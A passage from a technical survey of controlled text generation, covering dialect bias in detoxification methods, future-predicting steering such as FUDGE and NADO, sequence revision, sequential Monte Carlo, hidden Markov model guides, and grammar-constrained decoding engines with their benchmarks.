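That figure comes from an extreme setting and describes how well the steered model predicts existing tweets, not the quality of what it writes. The same pattern appeared on a smaller scale when human raters compared continuations from each steered model with those from ordinary GPT-2, using 50 prompts in each dialect. All the methods were worse at staying on topic for prompts in African-American English, and raters preferred GeDi's continuations on this measure half as often for those prompts as for prompts in White-Aligned English.

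Xu and colleagues trace the problem to the training labels. Annotators unfamiliar with African-American English often mistake it for abuse, and much real abuse mentions the groups it targets. The contrast in GeDi and DExperts cancels only what toxic and non-toxic examples have in common, so these misleading associations remain. If an identity term is three times as likely under the anti-expert as under the expert, DExperts at its usual strength of α = 2 divides that term's odds by nine, even in a friendly sentence.

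Later work has only partly addressed these findings. Liu and colleagues added human ratings. Their result with 650 comments means a team could train an anti-expert on a small, carefully labelled set, but they did not test whether this would reduce bias against dialects. Deng and Raffel trained RAD on the same public collection of comments that Xu and colleagues used, and evaluated detoxification with Perspective API, perplexity and a measure of how varied the wording was.

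More recent studies often replace toxicity classifiers with reward models trained on human preferences. Hu and colleagues test harmful requests, helpfulness and truthfulness, but their main experiments do not compare dialects or mentions of identity groups. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* treats safety as a separate cost and calculates the weight needed to satisfy a safety constraint, instead of setting it by trial and error. This makes the trade-off explicit, but a biased measure of harm would still produce biased text.

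Perspective API, the standard measure of toxicity, changes over time, so Deng and Raffel had to rescore the outputs of all the older methods before comparing them with RAD. The service will remain active only until December 31, 2026, according to its *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*. After that, researchers will need a different classifier to compare new methods with old ones, and will have to rescore the older outputs with it.

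## Sentence-level structure and token-by-token steering (2021–2026)

One offensive word can make a sentence toxic, so a program can often reduce toxicity by avoiding particular tokens. A rhyme, a fixed length or the order of an argument depends on the whole sentence or passage. Picking tokens in order does no harm to such structure by itself, but it is hard to judge from a prefix whether the whole text will meet a constraint. Critics often say that logit steering cannot handle such structure because it picks one token at a time. Kumar, Paria and Tsvetkov argue in *Gradient-Based Constrained Sampling from Language Models* that left-to-right methods fail to account for global context, and they also point out the difficulty of judging a prefix.

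### Exact steering in principle

At each step, FUDGE's rule multiplies the base model's probability for a token by P(a | x₁…xₜ) and divides it by P(a | x₁…xₜ₋₁). The probability of a whole steered text of n tokens is the product of these steps:

[P(x₁) · P(a|x₁) / P(a)] · [P(x₂|x₁) · P(a|x₁x₂) / P(a|x₁)] · … · [P(xₙ|x₁…xₙ₋₁) · P(a|x) / P(a|x₁…xₙ₋₁)]

Every prediction about an unfinished text appears once above the line and once below it in the next step, so they all cancel. Mathematicians call this telescoping. The base model's probabilities multiply to P(x), which leaves

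P(x) · P(a|x) / P(a)

By Bayes' rule this equals P(x|a), the exact distribution over texts with the attribute.

The proof holds for any attribute a, such as "this is a sonnet" or "the last sentence answers the first". If a program can check the finished text, P(a|x) is either 1 or 0, so the steered model never produces a text that fails, and the texts that pass keep their relative probabilities. Meng and colleagues prove that only one token-by-token rule gives this result.

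Rejection sampling reaches the same distribution but can take far longer. *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers* (Rohatgi, Shetty and colleagues, 2025) describes cases where steering never more than doubles the probability of any one token, yet rejection sampling needs about 2ⁿ attempts for a text of n tokens. For 20 tokens, that is about a million complete texts, whereas steering needs a few dozen token choices.

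All of this assumes an exact predictor. Suppose a line has to rhyme with "light", and the base model starts it with "Through" half the time and "Because" the other half. If the model finishes the line without steering, the line rhymes 90% of the time after "Through" and 10% after "Because".

| First token | Base model | Chance of a rhyme | Exact steering | Steering without prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
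| Through | 50% | 90% | 90% | 50% |
| Because | 50% | 10% | 10% | 50% |

Neither word rhymes with anything yet, so a program that scores only the text so far rates both words equally. It leaves their probabilities at 50 percent each and has to produce the rhyme later.

If the program then bans every ending that doesn't rhyme, all its lines rhyme, but half of them start with "Because", five times the correct share. In those lines, the ban has usually replaced the ending the base model would have chosen, so they may read badly. Multiplying the odds of a rhyme by four instead makes 97% of lines rhyme after "Through" but only 31% after "Because", or 64% overall. Without prediction, the program must either miss the attribute or force unlikely text.

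### What goes wrong in practice

FUDGE's couplets show that token-by-token steering can produce sentence-level structure such as metre, rhyme and a sentence that ends on the tenth syllable. FUDGE achieved all three in 44% of its lines, about twice the rate of a fine-tuned model. The task suited the method, because Yang and Klein used a simple syllable counter to track part of the structure. FUDGE still failed on most lines, and several separate weaknesses can cause such failures.

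PPLM scores only one token ahead, so it offers little guidance on choices whose effects appear ten tokens later. Dathathri and colleagues note that PPLM takes one step in its activations for each token instead of resampling the entire sentence at each step. This saves computation, but it means PPLM cannot judge and revise the sentence as a whole.

FUDGE predicts the finished text, but its predictions are least reliable at the start, where they matter most. The first few tokens can decide whether a rhyme is possible, yet they contain little evidence about the ending. Rohatgi and colleagues construct a case in which the predictor is always one token behind, so its estimate leaves out the candidate token. In the rhyme example, such a predictor would give both "Through" and "Because" 50%, the chance of a rhyme before the line began. Equal values cancel when the program rescales the probabilities,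 so steering has no effect, even though every estimate in their case is within a factor of two of the truth.

Smaller errors can build up. In another of their examples, the base model writes the letters a, b and c at random, and the attribute is that the text contains no c. The predictor is exact except that it overestimates by a small fraction ε whenever the latest letter is a. With ε = 10%, the steered model picks a 52.4% of the time instead of 50%. That adds about two extra a's in a text of 100 letters, which is hard to notice, but about 238 in 10,000 letters, nearly five standard deviations above the expected 5,000.

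Every text in this example still has the attribute. The error affects which valid texts the program produces, so a success rate alone would not reveal it. Rohatgi and colleagues also prove that errors do not build up if the predictions are consistent from one step to the next, in line with the tighter bound Meng and colleagues had found.

Structure often depends on how several properties occur together, which combining separate predictors can miss. Suppose there are two equally likely first tokens, and metre and rhyme each have a 50% chance after either one. After one token they always occur together, and after the other they never do. The true chances of getting both are 50% and 0%, but multiplying the separate predictions gives 25% for each token. The program then chooses the token that can't lead to both half the time, even though each predictor is exact.

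Steering also cannot change earlier tokens. Revision would be unnecessary with an exact predictor, because the program would never choose a token that makes the attribute impossible, but actual predictors make mistakes.

### How hard exact prediction is

Better training can reduce these mistakes, but for some attributes no practical predictor can be exact. The chance that an unfinished text will have an attribute is a sum of probabilities over every way of finishing it. *Semantic Probabilistic Control of Language Models* (2025) gives the example of the probability that a text of a given length ends in the word "love". With GPT-2's vocabulary and a text of ten tokens, there are more than 10⁴² ways to fill the first nine places.

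A large sum can have a shortcut, but Lin, Jaech and colleagues (2021) show in *Limitations of Autoregressive Models and Their Alternatives* that some have none, under a standard complexity-theory assumption slightly stronger than P ≠ NP. An autoregressive model writes left to right, giving a probability for each possible next token. They consider texts made of a logic formula followed by a solution, such as "(A₁ or not A₂ or A₃) and (A₁ or not A₄)" followed by 1101, which makes A₁, A₂ and A₄ true and A₃ false.

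Checking such a text is easy, but to give the right probability to the first digit after the formula, a model has to know whether any solution begins with that digit. That is as hard as solving the formula, a problem called SAT, which has no known fast general method. Lin and colleagues prove that no model can do it for all lengths unless its size or computation per token grows faster than any polynomial in the length of the text. More training data does not help. In a related construction, even estimating the probabilities to within a constant factor is too hard.

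The order of information in a text affects how hard it is for a left-to-right model to generate. *Provable Long-Range Benefits of Next-Token Prediction* (2025) describes documents that state a large number and then its prime factors. A program can produce them easily by choosing two primes and multiplying them before writing the document. The model has to write the product first, so it would need to factor a large number to continue correctly. If the factors came first, it would only have to multiply.

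Kim, Thonet and colleagues (2024), in *Guaranteed Generation from Large Language Models*, adapt the result of Lin and colleagues to steering. In their proof, a base model writes a puzzle and a proposed solution, and a fast program checks the solution. They show that if P ≠ NP, no efficient left-to-right model can always match the distribution of texts that pass such a check. A base model steered by a fast predictor is an efficient left-to-right model, so this limit applies to FUDGE as well as to any model fine-tuned for the task. Sentence-level structure therefore gives no reason in principle to prefer fine-tuning to steering.

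Even the probability of a simple attribute, such as length, can be hard to calculate. Pachet and Roy (2026), in *Hidden Biases in Conditioning Autoregressive Models*, construct a model that first writes m random binary digits, which stand for a proposed solution to a logic formula. The model then stops if the solution works, and writes one more token before stopping if it doesn't. The probability that it stops right after the digits is the number of solutions divided by 2ᵐ, so calculating that probability would give the number of solutions. Counting solutions is believed to be even harder than finding one. Calculating the probability of a given syllable count is at least as hard, because a text's syllable count equals its length when every token has one syllable.

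Pachet and Roy prove that no general method can be exact for every model, and they say this explains why language models often miss a metre by one syllable or produce an approximate rhyme. The proofs don't establish this explanation, because they use models built to encode logic problems. FUDGE's couplets suggest that, for ordinary English, a good estimate of whether a line will reach ten syllables may be quite easy to learn.

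There are also ways around the limit in these theorems. Pachet and Roy note that exact prediction is tractable if a small summary of the past determines both the model's next-token probabilities and the text's progress towards meeting the constraint. Lin and colleagues show that a model can gain power by writing hidden text before its visible output, which lets it work out a solution first. Scoring only complete texts can also help, but it makes generating one harder.

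### Learning from a whole-text checker

NADO keeps FUDGE's rule but trains the predictor directly on the structure the user wants. Meng and colleagues start with a checker that accepts or rejects a finished text. They sample texts from the base model, run the checker on each and train a neural network to predict the result from every prefix, penalising inconsistent predictions as described earlier. The network returns predictions for the whole vocabulary in one pass, and by their estimate generation takes at most twice as long as with the base model alone.

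NADO was tested on texts that had to include given words in a fixed order, with four words for news and seven for restaurant and shop reviews. A simple program can check this, so nobody has to label any texts. In the reported results, NADO included almost all the required words and had considerably higher BLEU scores than earlier methods designed for this task.

Using a single checker for the complete requirement avoids the independence assumption, but some of the training texts must pass it. A NADO predictor trained on FUDGE's texts, which had almost no correct couplets, would have learned to predict failure every time. Meng and colleagues suggest using the partly trained predictor to steer the base model towards successful texts, then training on the resulting samples. Each text is weighted by its probability under the base model divided by its probability under the steered model, to correct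 for the change in sampling. This helps only once the predictor has seen some successes. For a very rare structure, splitting it into parts, as Yang and Klein did, may be the only practical way to begin.

The theory also covers requests for a proportion of texts. If R is the predicted chance of success, R₀ is that chance before the first token and r is the wanted share, NADO multiplies the base probability of a token by

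(r / R₀) · R + ((1 − r) / (1 − R₀)) · (1 − R)

and rescales. In the rhyme example, R₀ is 0.5. To make 80% of lines rhyme, the program would choose "Through" 74% of the time and "Because" 26%.

A checker is also useful during generation. Kim and colleagues' GUARD method trains a copy of the model to approximate the wanted distribution, then rejects every text that fails the check. The output always meets the requirement, and the quality of the approximation determines how long this takes. If g is the ideal distribution, a′ the approximation and g′ the distribution after rejection, they prove that

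KL(g‖a′) = KL(g‖g′) − log(acceptance rate)

If the divergence on the left is 2.3, at least 10% of attempts pass, and there is a limit on how far the accepted texts can differ from the ideal. GUARD's approximation comes from training, but a steered base model could replace it. Rejection would then remove every couplet that FUDGE got wrong, and each correct one would take slightly more than two attempts on average.

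### Revising the whole sequence

Instead of predicting how a text will end, a program can write a complete draft and then change it. Kumar and colleagues' method, MuCoLa, does this with an energy function, a score for the whole text that is lower for better texts:

E(y) = −log P(y) − Σᵢ λᵢ(εᵢ − fᵢ(y))

P(y) is the language model's probability for the text y. Each fᵢ measures how badly the text breaks a constraint, and εᵢ is the highest acceptable value of fᵢ, such as a toxicity probability of 0.1. The weight λᵢ rises while the text breaks the constraint and falls towards zero once the text complies, so the user doesn't have to set it by hand.

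The program starts with a random token in each position and represents every token by its embedding, the list of numbers the language model takes as input for that token. In each round, it calculates how to change all the embeddings to lower the energy, moves them a small step in that direction and adds random noise. It then replaces each embedding with the nearest one that belongs to a real token. This kind of process is called Langevin dynamics. The noise lets repeated runs produce different texts. Kumar and colleagues run up to 250 rounds.

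Revising a whole sequence at once allows the first word to change because of a problem with the last one. COLD, which Qin and colleagues introduced in 2022, does this with Langevin dynamics, but it stores a score for every word in the vocabulary at each position, which takes much more space than an embedding. According to Kumar and colleagues, this slows convergence and makes texts of more than about 20 to 30 tokens hard to fit into the memory of common graphics cards.

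In tests on toxicity, sentiment and required keywords, MuCoLa matched or improved on competing methods, including FUDGE, GeDi and DExperts for toxicity and sentiment. Those tests provide little evidence of how well it would control metre or the order of an argument. MuCoLa also requires the user to fix the length in advance, have white-box access, and express every constraint as a function with a gradient, which a syllable count from a dictionary lacks. Scoring a finished text is easy, but finding a good one is still computationally difficult, and MuCoLa is not guaranteed to do so within 250 rounds.

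Rohatgi and colleagues add revision to ordinary steering with VGB, an algorithm that can either add a token or delete the latest one. It weights each possible next token by its base probability times the predicted chance of success with that token added, as FUDGE does, and weights deletion by the predicted chance of success for the current text.

This corrects the predictor that is one token late. After "Because", the prediction for the current text is still 50%, but the predictions for longer texts now average the true 10%, so the program goes back with probability 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.1), or 83%. After "Through", it goes back only 36% of the time. When the line reaches its second token, the split between the two openings is 79 to 21 instead of 50 to 50, and later deletions improve it further. If the program can check finished texts exactly and the predictor's errors stay within a fixed factor,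 VGB's distribution approaches the ideal one as the program takes more steps.

Ordinary steering takes n steps to generate n tokens, but VGB's guarantee requires more computation, with a number of steps that grows at least as fast as n². Rohatgi and colleagues tested VGB on balanced brackets, such as "[()]", where each closing bracket must match an earlier opening one. With a similar number of calls to the base model, no tested setting of either of two blockwise methods beat VGB on both accuracy and variety. When a small Qwen model wrote test cases for Python functions, VGB's output lengths were also closer to the correct distribution than ordinary steering's, with an error of 69.8 versus 92.2.

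### Sequential Monte Carlo

Another way to recover from an early mistake is to write several texts in parallel and drop the ones that turn out badly. Sequential Monte Carlo is a standard statistical method for doing this, and researchers have applied it to language models since 2023. Dang, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Bias in Locally Constrained Decoding via Tractable Proposals*, describe a step for k partial texts, called particles:

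1. The program adds a token to each particle, sampled from a distribution q, which may be the base model or a steered version of it.
2. It gives each particle a weight, w = φ(x₁…xₜ) / [φ(x₁…xₜ₋₁) · q(xₜ | x₁…xₜ₋₁)]. The potential φ scores how promising a partial text is, and for a finished text it has to be proportional to the wanted distribution.
3. It draws k new particles from the old ones in proportion to their weights, so good particles are copied and bad ones disappear.

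With ten particles in the rhyme example, about five start with "Through" and five with "Because". If φ is the base model's probability times the exact chance of a rhyme, the weights are in the ratio 9 to 1, and on average nine of the ten new particles start with "Through". A late prediction does less harm than in FUDGE, because particles with both openings are still available when the evidence appears. But if every particle has the wrong opening by then, the program cannot go back. As k grows, the results approach the exact distribution, but the program needs more computation.

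The potential is another form of future predictor, and much of the later research concerns how to obtain one. Twisted sequential Monte Carlo learns it with another neural network. *Improving Constrained Language Generation via Self-Distilled Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo* (2025) describes the method as a series of intermediate distributions that gradually approach the target. *Sampling for Quality* (2026) instead guides the particles with a reward, without further training. *Grammar Control for Language Learning with Sequential Monte Carlo* (2026) applies the approach to small models that have to use particular grammar. It uses a yes-or-no test for finished texts and a separate function to score prefixes.

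Dang and colleagues measured the effect of using more particles on database queries written by Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The program blocked tokens that would break the query language's grammar, which by itself distorts the model's probabilities. The share of queries that returned the right answer rose from 59.8% with one particle to 67.2% with eight.

### Hidden Markov models as guides

A hidden Markov model can be used to calculate a prediction instead of learning one for each attribute. This much simpler text model has a fixed number of hidden states. At each step it moves from one state to another and produces a token, with probabilities that depend only on the current state. It writes poor text by itself, but its small memory allows exact sums over possible continuations, as Pachet and Roy's analysis would suggest.

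Researchers set up such a guide by sampling many texts from the large language model and training the hidden Markov model to imitate them. They write the constraint as a finite automaton, a machine that reads a text token by token, moves between a limited number of states and accepts or rejects the text at the end. The constraint "the text ends in 'love'" needs only two states, one for when the latest token is "love" and one for when it is not.

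Let Wₜ(q, b) be the chance that the finished text will be accepted if the automaton is in state q and the hidden Markov model in state b after t tokens. The program starts from the end, where W is 1 for accepting states and 0 for the others, and works backwards:

Wₜ(q, b) = Σ P(b′ | b) · P(x | b′) · Wₜ₊₁(q′, b′)

The sum runs over all next tokens x and next hidden states b′, and q′ is the automaton's state after reading x. For the "love" example and a hidden Markov model with 128 states, the program tracks 256 combinations of hidden state and automaton state at each position instead of 10⁴² texts. It then multiplies the large model's probability for each token by the resulting chance of success. This is FUDGE's rule, except that the prediction is calculated rather than learned. A new constraint therefore requires a new automaton but no labelled texts or training.

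GeLaTo (Zhang and colleagues, 2023) introduced this approach for required keywords. Its successor, Ctrl-G (2024), extended the approach to any constraint that a deterministic automaton can express, including length limits. In such an automaton, each token leads from a given state to at most one next state. Some short rules therefore need very large deterministic automata. For example, checking whether the 20th token from the end is a keyword takes a separate state for each possible pattern of keywords and non-keywords in the last 20 tokens, or about a million states. A nondeterministic automaton, which can follow several paths at once, needs only about 20.

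*Provably Tractable NFA-Constrained Language Generation via HMMs* (Sun and Meel, 2026) handles nondeterministic automata by estimating the chance of success from random samples. Sun and Meel tested their system, NFA-LM, on 500 constraints, such as having the same keyword on both sides of a given word. The table shows the results for Gemma-4-E2B, a small open-weight model. GPT-5.6 Luna rated the quality of the successful texts from 1 to 4.

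| Method | Constraints met | Average time | Quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt only | 45.4% | 1.0 s | 2.70 |
| Blocking invalid tokens (XGrammar) | 100% | 2.5 s | 1.84 |
| Ctrl-G | 43.4% | 155.6 s | 2.71 |
| NFA-LM | 100% | 28.5 s | 2.48 |

The comparison between XGrammar and NFA-LM shows the same effect as the rhyme example on a larger scale. Both met every constraint, but XGrammar only blocks tokens that would make success impossible. When "uses" had to appear on both sides of "and", XGrammar finished a good sentence, wrote "end" dozens of times and added "and uses" just before the length limit. NFA-LM wrote one natural sentence, in which an actress uses a curling iron on her hair for a role "and uses the style in the film".

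Ctrl-G scored low because Sun and Meel chose constraint types that need very large deterministic automata and stopped each attempt after 256 seconds. Its quality score covers only the constraints it met, so the score is not directly comparable with NFA-LM's. GPT-5.6 Luna, a larger model, met 61.2% of the constraints when prompted.

Hidden Markov models can also supply the proposals for sequential Monte Carlo. Dang and colleagues compared three proposals on the database task. The first blocks tokens that break the grammar, the second also blocks tokens that leave too little room to finish within 128 tokens, and the third adds a hidden Markov model.

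| Proposal | 1 particle | 4 particles | 8 particles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grammar only | 59.8% | 65.4% | 67.2% |
| Grammar and length | 59.0% | 66.8% | 69.0% |
| Grammar, length and hidden Markov model | 56.2% | 67.9% | 69.1% |

Going from one particle to eight improved accuracy by 7 to 13 points. With eight particles, the best proposal beat the simplest by only about 2 points, which could be due to chance with 500 test questions. The length rule helped more clearly when the model had to call software functions in JSON, a structured data format. With 16 particles, it raised the share of valid outputs from 95.4% to 100%, because the program could no longer run out of space before closing its brackets. The length rule slowed ordinary generation by only 10%, while the hidden Markov model made it take 3.1 to 10.2 times as long, depending on the number of hidden states.

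NFA-LM's estimates are provably close to the hidden Markov model's exact probabilities, and the largest error in the tests was about 0.3%. The proof does not cover the difference between the hidden Markov model and the language model it approximates. A hidden Markov model with 128 states may predict well whether a keyword will appear, but it retains very little of a passage's meaning.

The constraint also has to fit an automaton. Nested structures of unlimited depth, such as brackets within brackets, need a more powerful kind of grammar. Sun and Meel cite a method for these whose running time grows with the 57th power of the text's length, which is too slow to use in practice. Attributes such as toxicity have no exact rules, so TRACE (Weng and colleagues, 2025), which applies probabilistic reasoning about future text to detoxification, uses a learned score instead of an automaton. For the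 order of an argument, an automaton can require "therefore" to come after two sentences beginning with "because", but only a reader or a trained model can judge whether the conclusion follows.

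## Constrained decoding (2021–2026)

A program that has an automaton for a rule can also skip prediction and block every token that would break the rule. This method, called constrained decoding, is the usual way to make a language model write text that other software has to read. Much of that text is JSON, which stores data as named fields inside braces. A JSON schema lists the fields a record must have and the type of value each one holds.

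### From a rule to a token mask

Before generation starts, an engine compiles the rule into an automaton or parser that reads text character by character. A finite automaton is enough for a fixed pattern such as a date. Brackets within brackets need a pushdown automaton, which also keeps a stack, a record of the structures that are still open. For each new token, the engine then goes through these steps:

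1. It updates the automaton with the token the model has just produced.
2. It finds every token that leaves the text completable, meaning that at least one continuation would satisfy the rule. The resulting list of allowed and forbidden tokens is the mask.
3. It sets the logits of the forbidden tokens to minus infinity. The softmax gives these tokens a probability of zero and rescales the rest, which keep their proportions.
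4. It samples one of the remaining tokens.

*Grammar-Constrained Decoding for Structured NLP Tasks without Finetuning* (2023) points out that masking forbidden tokens works with greedy decoding, beam search or top-k sampling, as long as the program has access to the model's next-token distribution. With top-k sampling, the program has to apply the mask before selecting the top k tokens, because the k most likely tokens may all be forbidden.

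Suppose a schema has a single field, "age", whose value is a whole number from 0 to 99, and the text so far is `{"age":`. The table shows five possible next tokens.

| Next token | Model's probability | Allowed? | Probability after masking |
|---|---|---|---|
| `"` | 50% | No, it starts a text value | 0% |
| `42` | 20% | Yes | 57% |
| `forty` | 15% | No | 0% |
| `4` | 10% | Yes | 29% |
| `42}` | 5% | Yes | 14% |

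The model was most likely to put the age in quotation marks, a common mistake that would make the record invalid. The allowed tokens together had 35% of the probability, so the engine divides each of their probabilities by 0.35. If the model picks `42`, only `}` can follow, because a third digit would take the number above 99. If it picks `4`, either another digit or `}` can follow. After `}`, the only allowed token is the one that ends the text.

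The token `42}` ends both a number and a record. Such overlaps are common because developers fix a model's vocabulary before anyone writes the schema. An engine that accepted only tokens matching a single element of the grammar would forbid `42}` and force the model to split the text in an unfamiliar way. *Guiding LLMs The Right Way* (2024) found that such misalignment between tokens and grammar can significantly lower accuracy. Its method, DOMINO, enforces the grammar while interfering as little as possible with the model's choice of tokens.

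The mask checks only the form of the answer, so `42` passes even if the person is 24. Blocking a token can even cause a wrong value. *JSONSchemaBench* (Geng, Cooper and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a hypothetical model that is about to answer "89,000" where the schema requires a plain number. The engine blocks the comma, and the model may then add the wrong number of zeros and write 890000.

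### Engines and their speed

Llama 3.1 has a vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens, and running an automaton on all of them at every step would slow generation considerably. In *XGrammar*, Dong, Ruan and colleagues (2024) found that for nearly all tokens, validity depends only on the current position within a grammar rule. Inside a quoted string, for example, almost any token is valid. Their engine computes and stores these results in advance. With a grammar for JSON, only 1,134 tokens required checking the rest of the automaton's stack, typically because they ended one structure and continued into another, as `42}` does. Precomputing what can follow each rule reduced that number to 120. The engine checks the remaining tokens while the graphics card runs the model, so the checks add little delay.

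AI agents, in which a model calls software tools, made compilation a bottleneck because each request may come with a different set of tools and therefore a different grammar. In *XGrammar-2*, Li, Dong and colleagues (2026) simulated 100 requests, each with 500 tools drawn at random from a pool of 1,908. No request could reuse a whole grammar from an earlier one, but 95.6% of the component structures had already appeared. XGrammar-2 stores these components separately and postpones some of the compilation until generation reaches the relevant part of the grammar. On a set of realistic function calls, it compiled a grammar in about 10 milliseconds, whereas the original XGrammar took more than 1,000.

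XGrammar-2 can also switch the mask on and off within a reply. The model writes freely until it produces a tag that opens a tool call. The engine then enforces the grammar for that tool's arguments before returning to free text. In tests of complete function calls with four models of up to 8 billion parameters, results were within 6% of those for unconstrained generation.

Constrained decoding can be faster than ordinary generation because an engine can insert text the schema requires, such as field names, without running the model. Geng and colleagues measured this with Llama-3.1-8B on schemas for function calls. Unconstrained generation took 15.4 milliseconds per token, while the Guidance engine took 6.4. Another engine, Outlines, which converts each schema into a regular expression, took 30.3 milliseconds per token after 3.5 seconds of compilation.

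### When the guarantee fails

Masking guarantees that an output satisfies the schema only if the engine supports all the features the schema uses. JSONSchemaBench tests this support with 9,558 schemas, most of them from real software projects. Geng and colleagues had Llama-3.2-1B generate one output per schema and counted how many complied. An engine also failed if it rejected the schema or took more than 40 seconds to compile it or to generate the output.

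| Engine | Function calls | GitHub schemas, 10–30 fields | GitHub schemas, 30–100 fields | GitHub schemas, 100–500 fields |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No mask | 90% | 65% | 38% | 13% |
| Guidance | 96% | 86% | 69% | 41% |
| Llama.cpp | 95% | 75% | 57% | 39% |
| XGrammar | 93% | 79% | 52% | 28% |
| Outlines | 95% | 59% | 29% | 3% |

Masking added little on simple function calls, even for this small model. On large schemas, the best engine more than tripled the success rate, but the rate stayed below 50%. Outlines did worse than the unmasked model on all three sets of GitHub schemas, mainly because it timed out.

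Engines also differ in how they handle features they don't fully support. Geng and colleagues tested the versions available in early 2025 on the official JSON Schema test suite, which covers 45 groups of features. XGrammar let through at least one invalid record in 38 groups, and Guidance did so in only one. But Guidance refused to compile at least one schema in 25 groups, compared with three for XGrammar. Users can see a refusal, but when an engine ignores part of a schema, nothing ensures that the model's output follows that part.

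### Prefix-checkable rules

In a footnote to the FUDGE paper, Yang and Klein call a rule "prefix-checkable" if a program can guarantee that the text follows it simply by never choosing a word that immediately breaks it. Masking can enforce these rules, while others call for steering. Metre and rhyme are prefix-checkable in a system like Hafez, but topic and formality are not.

A parser can reject `{"age":forty` because no continuation would make it valid. A letter that begins "Hey, gonna" can still turn out to be formal, since the next sentence might explain that the writer is quoting somebody. Suppose those two words reduce the chance that the finished letter will be formal from 40% to 5%. A mask would still allow them because the chance is above zero, but a future predictor would multiply their weight by one-eighth relative to words that left the chance at 40%.

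Constrained decoding is a cruder version of FUDGE's rule that replaces the predicted chance of success with 1 if success is possible and 0 if it isn't. It needs no training data and far less computation than running a predictor on every candidate. XGrammar-2 took an average of 0.13 milliseconds to build a mask for the JSONSchemaBench schemas. If the engine supports the whole constraint and the output finishes before reaching the length limit, it always complies, which FUDGE cannot guarantee.

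A mask has no strength setting, and it can enforce only a narrow range of constraints. A list of banned words is easy to enforce, but it did little to reduce toxicity in Gehman and colleagues' test, because text can be toxic without any of those words. Masks and predictors can work together, since both act on the logits. A program could use a mask to keep a customer service reply in valid JSON and a predictor to make the message inside it more formal.

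### How masking distorts probabilities

Treating every possible success as equally likely also distorts the model's distribution, as the rhyme example showed. Park, Wang and colleagues demonstrate this in *Grammar-Aligned Decoding* (2024) with a grammar that accepts 00000 and any five-digit binary string starting with 1. They asked the language model Mixtral for a binary string ending in 1. About 90% of its strings ended in 1 without a mask, but only 30% did with one. The mask allowed the model to start with 0, but then forced it to write 00000.

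*The Parser Already Knows* (2026) works through the same grammar with a model that gives every string of five digits the same probability. The grammar accepts 17 strings, so each should have a probability of 1/17. Masking gives 00000 a probability of 1/2, because the model starts with 0 half the time and the mask then allows only 0s. The other 16 strings get 1/32 each.

The correction is FUDGE's rule with "the text obeys the grammar" as the attribute. Park and colleagues call the predicted chance of this "expected future grammaticality". After an initial 0, the remaining four binary digits must all be zeros, which has a 1/16 chance if they are random. After an initial 1, any digits are allowed, so the chance is 1. Multiplying each first digit's probability by its chance and rescaling gives 0 the correct probability of 1/17. *Attention Meets Reachability* (2026) derives the same correction,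 using the term "survival probability".

Since exact prediction is impractical for a real language model, Park and colleagues' algorithm, ASAp, estimates this chance from earlier samples. It starts as ordinary masking, with an estimate of 1 for every prefix that could still become valid. After each sample, it works backwards through the text and updates the estimate c for every prefix:

c(x₁…xₜ) = Σ p(xₜ₊₁ | x₁…xₜ) · c(x₁…xₜ₊₁)

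The sum runs over all possible next tokens, and c is 0 for any prefix that breaks the grammar. If the first sample in the example is 00000, the estimate for 0000 becomes 1/2, because half of the model's continuations are invalid. The estimates for 000, 00 and 0 become 1/4, 1/8 and 1/16. The last figure is exact, so the second sample comes from the right distribution. But if the first sample is 11111, ASAp's estimates for strings that start with 0 don't change.

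Park and colleagues prove that the estimates eventually become exact, but this can take a long time. They tested ASAp with Mistral-7B on 36 problems, taking 2,000 samples for each. Most of the problems required short programs that followed a grammar. On one that combined people's names, 1,588 of ASAp's programs were correct, compared with 12 from ordinary masking. On another, which turned names into initials, ASAp produced 69 correct programs and masking produced 363. The estimates were still far from exact on the second problem, and masking happened to favour the most likely answer. Even exact estimates would only reproduce the model's relative probabilities for valid programs, which helps if the model tends to give correct ones higher probability.

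*Constrained Sampling for Language Models Should Be Easy* (2025) notes that ASAp can need thousands of samples before it starts to converge, and proposes Markov chain Monte Carlo, a family of methods that repeatedly move from one sample to another. *Approximately Aligned Decoding* (2024) and *AdapTrack* (2025) also try to bring constrained output closer to the model's own distribution.

Another option is to train the model to work well under the mask. *GrammarRL* (2026) generates several complete outputs with the mask on, assigns each a reward, and raises the probability of the choices that led to good outputs, subject to a KL penalty. This avoids extra sampling when the model is in use, but it changes the weights, which constrained decoding normally leaves unchanged. Sequential Monte Carlo reduces the bias without changing the weights.

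### Do format restrictions harm reasoning?

Distorted probabilities might make a model's answers worse, and *Let Me Speak Freely* (Tam, Wu and colleagues, 2024) appeared to confirm this. Tam, Wu and colleagues gave several models reasoning problems and compared answers in ordinary language with answers in formats such as JSON. Stricter formats generally lowered accuracy. On classification tasks, such as choosing a diagnosis from 49 diseases, JSON often did as well as free text or better, possibly because it limited the model to the available options.

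Part of the loss in reasoning came from the order in which the model wrote its reply. In one task, the model had to join the last letters of four names. In JSON mode, which ensures valid JSON but does not enforce a particular schema, GPT-3.5 Turbo put the answer before the reasoning in every reply, so it answered without working through the problem first.

Tam and colleagues also tested GPT-4o mini with a newer service that enforces a full schema. The table gives the model's accuracy, averaged over differently worded prompts.

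| Task | Free text | JSON requested in the prompt | JSON mode | Schema enforced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 94.6% | 87.2% | 87.0% | 91.7% |
| Tracking shuffled objects | 82.9% | 81.5% | 76.4% | 81.8% |
| Last letters | 83.1% | 84.7% | 76.0% | 86.1% |

Enforcing the schema gave higher accuracy on all three tasks than only asking for JSON, although the results varied by several points between prompts. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that masking itself causes the loss of accuracy.

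Kurt replied to the study in *Say What You Mean*, written for .txt, a structured-generation developer with an interest in the outcome. One of the study's JSON prompts, Kurt showed, included the instruction to "use the tool" but did not describe the tool or mention JSON. Kurt rewrote the prompts for Llama-3-8B and found that structured output did slightly better than unstructured output on each task: 78% against 77% for mathematics, 77% against 73% for last letters, and 44% against 41% for shuffled objects. The last-letter test had only 150 questions, so the four-point lead amounts to six answers.

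Kurt's analysis of the original data is more persuasive. The same recorded free-text replies scored 35% when a strict pattern extracted the answers, 57% when a second language model did, and 61% when a more flexible set of patterns did. Any comparison between free text and JSON therefore also depends on how researchers extract answers from the free text. Geng and colleagues repeated the three tasks with Llama-3.1-8B, and none of the four engines scored below the unmasked model. Guidance scored about three points above it on each task.

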